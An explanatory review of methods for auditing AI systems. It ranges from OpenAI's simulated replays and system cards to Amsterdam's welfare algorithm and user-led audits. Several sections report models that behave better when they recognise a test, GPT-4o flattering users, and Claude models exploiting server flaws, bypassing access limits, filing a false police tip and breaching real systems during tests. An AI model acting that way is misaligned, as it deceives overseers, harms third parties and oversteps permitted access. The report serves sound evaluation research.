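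Outside auditors don't have the conversations, so the researchers tried a substitute: WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. With 100,000 of those conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An independent auditor could use it to compare models roughly. But these conversations began on ChatGPT, and nobody has shown that they predict the behaviour of another company's models equally well.

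### Agents and simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because a programming agent, for example, may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files and servers that have since changed. Giving an untested model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model stand in for the agent's tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system would probably have given. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past commands with their results, and it can read from some network services but not change them. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming agent. Another model then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to pick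 the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That test shows only that the sessions look real to a language model. Checking the forecasts requires comparing them with the agent's later behaviour. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. The forecast rates of misbehaviour for its successor, GPT-5.5, were higher than GPT-5.4's in most categories, but the study reports no check of them after release. OpenAI has kept using the method. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which graders flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

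### Models that recognise a test

Realism also matters because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can change how the model behaves. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it will pass the test and then misbehave in use.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six groups of conventional tests as tests, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% of the records from one set of alignment tests and 76% from another, compared with 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones.

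So the simulation largely removed the cues. But the comparison favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the new model has to continue a conversation whose earlier replies an older model wrote, and it might detect the difference in style.

Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes behaviour in some recent models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative. It came from a few days' work on a single task, chosen because an earlier experiment had suggested that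 it would be revealing. If the result holds more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises could understate its cheating by a factor of about five.

Anthropic looks for the same thing inside its models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's figures for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. An investigator with white-box tools examined transcripts of automated audits, and in 43% of them it linked the model's sense of being tested to a choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate what the models would have chosen otherwise. The criticism is fair, because those choices could be anything from wording an answer slightly more carefully to holding back from sabotage. Running an experiment like peralice's across the whole audit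 would narrow the range of possibilities. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits on its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter its users. The model praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced people's anger and doubts. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, though some of its testers had partly noticed it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

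OpenAI described what had gone wrong in an account published on 2 May 2025. The update had done well in standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery, so OpenAI had no measurement to weigh against the good results. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It thought that part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another signal that limited flattery.

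If a trial measures approval, flattery will count as a success, at least in the short run. The hospital that predicts bills to find its sickest patients makes a similar mistake. In both cases, the measure works but measures the wrong thing. The testers' unease was better evidence here, although it was vague and nobody could have said how often the model would misbehave. OpenAI later said it would give such impressions more weight and let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good.

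A replay might have caught the flattery, since it was common and a grader told to look for it would probably have seen the rate jump. But someone would have had to think of checking for it, or the automated audit would have had to recognise it as a fault. Even with flattery on the list of categories, the forecast could have been too low. The closest category in the later study was encouraging emotional reliance, and for GPT-5.4 the simulation missed a rise from about 13 to 32 cases per 100,000. Reliance may build up over many conversations, which a replay of single replies is poorly suited to show.

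### What the tests changed for one model

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report how it tested the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, illustrates how test results do and don't affect a release.

Anthropic first tested for catastrophic risks. It concluded that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but not design new ones, and released it with the extra biological safeguards already used on its Fable models. It also judged that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and outside testers' findings were consistent with this.

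Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessors on every test of hacking ability that Anthropic reported. The company therefore temporarily set its jailbreak filters more cautiously than usual while it works on reducing false alarms. More cautious filters block more harmless requests, presumably including some from legitimate security researchers.

In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 had improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). As a programming and computer-using agent, tested without the released product's safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results did not hold back the release, which may have been reasonable given the added safeguards. Readers can't easily tell, because most of the results compare Opus 5.5 with earlier models on the same tests. It would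 be easier to hold the company to a forecast of how often the released product would help with surveillance.

The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November, covers much the same ground. In a review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the card also includes a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an independent evaluator. The model's safeguards determine who may use it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in hacking and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

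### When the test does the harm

OpenAI simulated its agents' tools partly to keep an untested model away from live systems. Several tests in 2026 lacked that protection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, disclosed that Claude models had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and bypassed restrictions on data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

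Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved killing, it used a Philadelphia police form to send in a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The test's designers had a blind spot, since Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

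More serious cases came from tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. An outside partner had built the tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude's belief about its surroundings therefore came partly from the testers, so it is hard to use these cases as evidence of how it would treat systems it knew to be real.

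Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and missed one of the four. The company found it in August while preparing files for METR, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, though a Claude model was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models.

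In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access for a hacking exercise run without the usual safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

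Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the first incidents, Anthropic paused some training and also paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company has built to watch tests as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company had also cut live internet access for its internal evaluations by the time it disclosed the October cases. According to Bot Mutiny, the access will stay off until Anthropic has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Until then, Anthropic will have to test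 its agents on imitations of the web, which will take more care to build as models get better at recognising them.

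## Case reports from developers and public agencies

OpenAI could simulate its releases because it had more than a million past conversations to replay. A hospital or city adopting its first AI system has no such records, so its staff usually work through a questionnaire, a checklist or a fixed series of stages. Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from case reports, which can show that a procedure can find a fault but not how often it misses one, because the faults were not planted and their total number is unknown.

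Published cases probably also make audits look better than they are. Developers have little reason to publicise an audit that missed a serious fault, and organisations that never look for faults have nothing to report. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives two examples of the latter. Rotterdam's city government told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

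### Five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues divide an internal audit into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They illustrate the stages with an imaginary company that wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | The photo booth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the system is for and whom it could harm | Ethical review, social impact assessment | The worst outcome seems to be an unhappy customer |
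| Mapping | Find out who is involved, interview the engineers, start listing possible failures | Map of the people involved, interview notes | The booth may exclude autistic people and people from cultures with other customs about smiling |
| Collecting documents | Gather records of the data and the model, and write any that are missing | Checklist, model card, description of the dataset | Only about 22% of the people in the training photographs are over 46 |
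| Testing | Try inputs that are likely to make the system fail | Test results, chart of risks | The model does worse on some under-represented groups |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's standards and agree on repairs | Repair plan, design history, final report | The company adds more varied faces and turns the smile trigger off by default |

Raji and colleagues' other example is a tool for screening reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so they suggest that the company might delay or cancel the project at the last stage.

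Both examples are hypothetical, so they show what auditors would record but not whether the framework catches faults a company would otherwise have missed. The framework also doesn't specify how small a gap between groups must be for a company to accept it. Safety engineers normally set such limits in advance, and Raji and colleagues think auditors could develop similar ones for ethical risks. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are examining, which can turn an audit into reputation management.

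### Ranking what could go wrong

During the mapping stage, the auditors begin a failure mode and effects analysis, a method that engineers use in aerospace and medical devices. A team lists the ways a design could fail, works out the consequences of each failure and decides which to deal with first. In a common version, the team scores three factors from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

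Here is how a team might rank three failures of a car's sign detector, with invented scores.

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses stop signs partly covered by snow | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| The detector reads a speed limit sticker on the back of a lorry as a road sign | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| The camera stops sending pictures | 9 | 3 | 1 | 27 |

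A dead camera sets off an alarm at once, but the snow failure barely changes the average test score. If the team multiplied only severity and likelihood, the order would be reversed, with the camera at 27, the lorry at 24 and the snow at 18. Raji and colleagues use only those two factors in their risk chart. That is a drawback when looking for blind spots, which are by definition faults the makers haven't noticed.

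The scores are less exact than they look. If another team gave the snow failure 7, 2 and 5, its priority would be 70 and it would drop just below the lorry. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, warn that the method has problems with reproducibility and incompleteness. Incompleteness matters more for blind spots, because a team that never thinks of snow won't include it in the table. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using the analysis to get people thinking, but not to decide whether a system is acceptable.

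### A hip fracture model that beat radiologists

Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages for hospitals. They separated the tasks of developers, who can change a model, from those of hospital staff, who can only change how they use it. They also counted a correct answer as an error if the model reached it in a flawed way, for example by diagnosing skin cancer from a surgeon's pen marks instead of the mole.

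Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, used this method on a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. They had built the model from 45,786 images taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, and they audited it before any clinical use.

The researchers first gave the model a conventional test on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. The model's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California, its AUC was still 0.980.

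The researchers then listed the ways the model could fail and compared its accuracy across types of patient and fracture. A radiologist also looked for patterns in all its errors, using heat maps that showed which parts of each image had influenced the model most. The model made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, which can leave bones enlarged and misshapen.

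A hospital has to choose a cut-off score above which it treats an X-ray as showing a fracture. The cut-off from Adelaide also gave a substantially different balance of missed fractures and false alarms on the Stanford images. AUC doesn't measure this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. If another hospital's equipment lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but more fractures would fall below the cut-off.

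The method can find important faults even in a model that outperforms specialists on average. But the evidence about abnormal bones is weak, because such an accurate model makes few errors on 400 images and the researchers did not run significance tests on the groups. It is also unclear how much the full procedure added, since a radiologist might have noticed the same pattern just by reading through the errors.

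The audit also left out all hips with metal implants, which made up 27% of the Adelaide hip images. The researchers had removed them because they considered fractures after surgery a separate problem. The audit therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if a hospital ran it on such X-rays by mistake.

### The AI Blindspot cards

*AI Blindspot* (Calderon, Taber and colleagues, 2019) is a deck of cards designed to start a discussion in teams that aren't ready for a full audit. The original deck had nine prompts, and the current version on the MIT Media Lab site has eleven. The planning cards cover purpose, representative data, privacy and "abusability" (how someone might misuse the system). The building cards cover optimization criteria, discrimination by proxy and explainability. The deployment cards cover generalization error (the system fails because conditions differ from its training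 data) and people's right to contest a decision. The newer monitoring cards cover consultation and independent oversight.

In the original deck, each card has a summary, suggested actions, an example and a list of people to consult. The example for generalization error is Facebook's attempt to detect videos of mass shootings automatically. The training videos showed shootings from a bystander's point of view, so the system missed footage from the attackers' head-mounted cameras. The deck also includes a "joker card" for oversights that its designers didn't foresee.

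It is not known whether the cards work. Calderon and colleagues mention user feedback sessions but don't report any results, and the MIT Media Lab site has no evaluation either. The examples describe failures that were already known, so they don't show that a team with the cards would have prevented them. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same project plan with a deliberate oversight, handing the cards to half the teams, and comparing how many in each half find the oversight.

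A case from IQT Labs, part of an organisation that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, shows how useful the question about representative data can be. Its auditors used an ethics framework for intelligence agencies instead of the cards. Among other tools, they examined FakeFinder, which combines several models to detect deepfakes (videos manipulated with AI). The models had been among the most accurate of more than 35,000 entries in a Facebook competition.

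In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen reports that every labelled deepfake in the competition's training data was a face swap, in which one person's face appears on another's body. The organisers had not told the competitors about this limitation, and many of the models were good at detecting face swaps but failed on other deepfakes. In a separate test, one model was over six times as likely to wrongly flag a video if it showed an East Asian face as if it showed a White one.

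Brennen partly credits the audit teams' range of professions, which included lawyers and designers as well as data scientists, and their starting assumption that every tool was flawed. This is plausible, but IQT Labs had no comparison team made up only of data scientists. Brennen also points out that the training-data problem would have been harmless if the tool's makers had called it a face swap detector, since users would then have known what it could do.

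### Canada's impact assessment

Some governments require public agencies to assess the risks of systems that make decisions about people before buying or building them. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that Canada has required its Algorithmic Impact Assessment since April 2019, and that its users include the federal police and the employment, transport and veterans' departments.

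The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's assessment is an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version, described in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department is taking to reduce it. An earlier version had 51 and 34. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which 55 are for questions about data, 52 for questions about the effects on people, and only 15 for the section on the algorithm itself.

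The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department gets at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from its risk score. It then divides the result by 169 to find the system's impact level:

| Level | Impact | Share of maximum risk score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Suppose a system has 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the department can deduct 15%, which lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and the system to Level II. With 61, the department could not deduct anything.

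At every level, departments have to consult their lawyers, test and monitor the results, and give people a way to challenge decisions, but the requirements for peer review and human involvement increase with the level. An early draft of the rules, the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also tied approval to the level. Level I systems needed no special approval, Levels II and III needed approval from a government review board, and Level IV also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board, which sets management rules for federal departments.

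Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, when they publish the results. Repeating it is sensible because the finished system may differ from the plan. But a department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, since it makes the deduction harder to get. For risk questions, it lets a department get a lower impact level by not knowing about a risk, which is the wrong incentive in a search for blind spots.

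The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* is a completed assessment of a model that ranks employment insurance claims waiting for recalculation so that officers can handle the most important first. When the department was asked how it would keep the system to its stated purpose, it began its answer by calling "strict adherence" to the Treasury Board's guidelines crucial. Readers can learn little from general assurances like this about what the department will check. The questionnaire helps determine how much scrutiny a system needs, but the department still has to test the system to find out where it fails.

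### A checklist for European regulators

In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a more detailed audit checklist, *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023). An outside expert wrote it, and it does not necessarily reflect the board's official position. The checklist starts with a model card, which summarises the system's purpose, data and known results, and a system map, which shows how the model fits into the surrounding software and the human decisions that follow.

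The auditor then looks for places where bias could enter, from the collection of data to the effects of decisions on the world. Next come statistical tests. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which two groups get a certain result, the auditor can start with

risk difference = p₁ − p₂
risk ratio = p₁ / p₂

For high-risk systems, Galdon Clavell also recommends an adversarial audit after launch, in which auditors interview users or create fake profiles to see how the system treats them. The auditors write an internal report, a public report and regular follow-ups.

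Most items on the checklist are yes/no questions, and many cite the relevant article of EU privacy law. Raji and colleagues advise against yes/no questions because people can tick them off without thinking, and prefer that engineers describe how they assess a risk. Galdon Clavell partly avoids this problem by telling inspectors to look for evidence behind each answer. But an honest auditor could hardly answer yes to the question of whether anyone has verified that the training data had no previous biases.

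The checklist doesn't include a worked case. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that even a thorough audit can miss things, and that auditing an existing system does not prompt anyone to ask whether it should exist. Both problems came up in Amsterdam, where the city had carried out similar tests and consultations on a welfare model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check, a model intended to take over the caseworker's first check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save €2.4 million a year.

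*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, describes the city's attempt to build a fair AI system for welfare. The city gave the reporters the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The reporters therefore had to trust the city's figures. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, though the differences didn't change the overall findings.

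Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudices the investigators had.

Before it could test for bias, the city had to decide what counted as fair. These Lighthouse Reports figures for the original model show why that choice mattered.

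| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on every measure except the last, with a risk ratio of about 1.5 on the first. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

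That choice involves a trade-off, because the share of a group wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong (for non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%). If the model flags one group more often, it can wrongly flag equal shares of both groups only if its flags are less reliable for the group it flags less often. The city could not determine by testing whether that difference in reliability was fair.

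### The correction and the pilot

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Experts then reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

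The data scientists corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases that had not, they did the reverse. In further tests, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. But the correction addressed only nationality, and on one measure it widened the gap between parents and other applicants. The city didn't notice because it had not tested for bias against parents.

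Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that the corrected model could still be unfair to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background. *Gender Shades* had found this kind of problem in commercial face analysis. But the city was satisfied with its results. In the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, it described the bias analysis and said it would decide after a pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents.

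The Smart Check pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off score that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, a much higher share than among ordinary applications, and the city could have raised the cut-off to allow for this. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, because there were only 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 22% gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. A gap at least that large in either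 direction would occur by chance about one time in seven.

The accounts also differ on how the pilot worked. According to Lighthouse Reports, it ran from June to August and the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The Pulitzer Center article gives March as the planned start and says a person reviewed the same applications as the model.

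Smart Check is unusual among published cases because it documents what an audit missed. Early tests caught a serious bias before it affected anyone, but the corrected model that the city then approved turned out to be biased when piloted. This supports the view that passing such tests doesn't guarantee fairness in use. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, goes further and argues that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred." That is too strong, because the early tests revealed bias while the model's flags still had no consequences.

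### The welfare clients' council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, they reduced the number of facts the model would use and left out age.

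These changes didn't satisfy the council. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop. It called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The low fraud rate alone doesn't show that the algorithm was disproportionate, because Smart Check was also meant to find honest mistakes. But the council had questioned whether the city should be scoring welfare applicants at all, and bias tests could not resolve that.

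Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have agreed, and says its members feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles in the national childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, says the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" the council had opposed the pilot.

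In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the contract with Deloitte.

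The caseworkers then went back to checking applications by themselves, although the city's own analysis had found that they were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objects that the city avoided dealing with this bias by stopping the project. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always said so. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

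## Studies of audits led by users and affected communities

Amsterdam's council of welfare clients objected to Smart Check before the city ran its first bias test. Advocates of end-user audits, in which ordinary users or affected people choose what to test and judge the results, think people who live with a system often notice harms that its makers don't think to look for. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives two reasons. Expert auditors may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and some harms arise only when people use a system in ways the auditors did not anticipate. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts as auditors of public-sector AI, adds that citizens know what people in their area need and would consider fair.

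Much of the support for this claim comes from cases in which users found a fault on their own. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) collects 15 of them, in systems such as image cropping, machine translation and credit scoring. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some user-driven audits have led large companies to change or withdraw an algorithm, or lawmakers to propose new policies.

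Like the case reports from developers and agencies, these 15 cases can't show how often users miss a fault, and the researchers chose them as illustrations. The users also had far more chances to find a fault than a test team has before release. A fair test would give users and experts the same system and amount of time, then compare what they found. Researchers have mostly built tools for users and tried them out on small groups, which is easier.

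### Questions for a city government

Under a 2017 law, Seattle must publish a list of its surveillance technologies, write an impact report on each one and take public comments before the city council considers approving it. To comment usefully, residents need to know what to ask. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Young and colleagues, 2019) reports that even the city's own staff did not consider any of the listed technologies to be algorithmic, although several used machine learning.

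The researchers first planned a checklist of red flags for officials. Their main partner, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington, persuaded them to write for community organisers instead. Organisers who saw early drafts asked for less technical material, so the researchers replaced explanations of machine learning with questions such as whether operators learn how accurate the system is. Three paid panels of activists then asked for a shorter, clearer version.

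*An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished Algorithmic Equity Toolkit. A resident starts with a flowchart of yes/no questions, such as whether a technology makes predictions, to find out whether it is an automated decision system. A map and a list of definitions explain how the parts of such a system fit together. On a worksheet, the resident compares the vendor's and the agency's stated purposes for the system with the ways someone could misuse it.

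The last part is a list of questions for officials and vendors, including whether anyone besides the manufacturer has tested the system's accuracy, how it will perform where the city plans to use it, and whether the agency will reuse the data for another purpose. Some are about errors, and others are about injustices that would remain even if the system made no errors. The community groups wanted hard questions that an official could answer. The questions are open-ended, which avoids the weakness that Raji and colleagues saw in yes/no checklists.

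In June 2020, members of local civil rights groups tried the toolkit in a one-hour online meeting. They applied it to risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, a face recognition app and a Covid contact-tracing app. Krafft and colleagues report that participants did so readily, that most found the questions very useful, and that two planned to use the material in campaigns for state laws. But the ACLU had published the toolkit and ran the meeting, so people may have been reluctant to criticise it. Nobody put the questions to an agency during the meeting, so the meeting doesn't show whether the answers would have exposed a blind spot.

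In *Toward situated interventions for algorithmic equity*, Katell and colleagues (2020) conclude more broadly from the project that if critics describe a harm as bias, the obvious remedy is more accurate data, and people may never ask, as the council in Amsterdam did, whether to use the technology at all.

### From one person's ratings to a whole system

A user who thinks a content filter treats their community unfairly may have only a few examples, which a developer can dismiss as bad luck. Proving a pattern could require the user to judge thousands of comments. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built IndieLabel, a web tool to reduce this work, and tested it on Perspective API, a widely used service that scores online comments for toxicity.

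The user first rates a small number of comments. IndieLabel then predicts how the same user would rate all the other comments in the test set, using a technique called collaborative filtering. This is possible because the filter's training data record what each individual annotator thought of a comment, so the tool can look for annotators who tend to agree with the user. In the simplest version of the technique,

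predicted rating = Σ (similarity × annotator's rating) / Σ similarity

where the sums run over the annotators who rated the comment. Suppose one annotator has a similarity of 0.9 to the user and rated a comment 4 out of 4 for toxicity, while another has a similarity of 0.1 and rated it 1. The predicted rating is (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1) / 1.0, or 3.7. If the filter considers the comment harmless, the user and the filter probably disagree about it.

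IndieLabel shows users the topics with the most disagreement and examples of likely errors, and helps them write a report. Lam, quoted by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says the aim is for users to "convince developers the problem deserves their attention".

Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit the filter. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, which suggests that the method works. They also found some that had received little attention, such as the filter missing veiled hate and penalising slurs reclaimed by the groups they once targeted. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about users, since it at least compares their findings with what experts had reported. But the experts had not used the same tool or worked for the same length of time, and a developer may know about a problem without publishing it.

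The predictions are likely to be least accurate for the people who need them most. If few annotators share a user's background, the tool has little data from similar people and may replace the user's view with a more common one. Users should therefore check a sample of the predicted ratings before relying on them in a report.

WeAudit, which Deng and colleagues published in 2025, focuses on what happens to a report after users write it. Deng and colleagues designed it with users and industry practitioners. Users look for harmful patterns in an image generator's pictures, discuss them with other users and write reports that practitioners can act on. The researchers evaluated WeAudit in a three-week study with users and in interviews with practitioners who work on generative AI. Such interviews can show whether a report is clear and detailed enough to use, but not whether a company would fix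 the fault.

### Audits of systems already in use

A Colorado labour union that represents ride-hailing drivers had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some of its organisers thought that legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because they could cite internal data. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, describe how the union and the researchers gathered data of their own. An organiser suggested measuring the "take rate", the share of the fare that the company keeps:

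take rate = company's fees / (passenger's price − tips) × 100

The researchers planned to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter the price they had paid. The drivers immediately objected that Uber might remove a driver from the app if a passenger complained, a serious harm that the researchers had overlooked. The researchers then switched to a payroll data service that, with the driver's permission, retrieves the price and the driver's pay from Uber.

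The drivers were less reliable about numbers. In a survey, they guessed on average that Uber kept 55% of the fare, when it kept 33%. They were right that it kept more than the 21% they considered fair. Across 76,625 trips by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, the average take rate was about 30%. The researchers excluded trips on which Uber had lost money, which raises this average somewhat.

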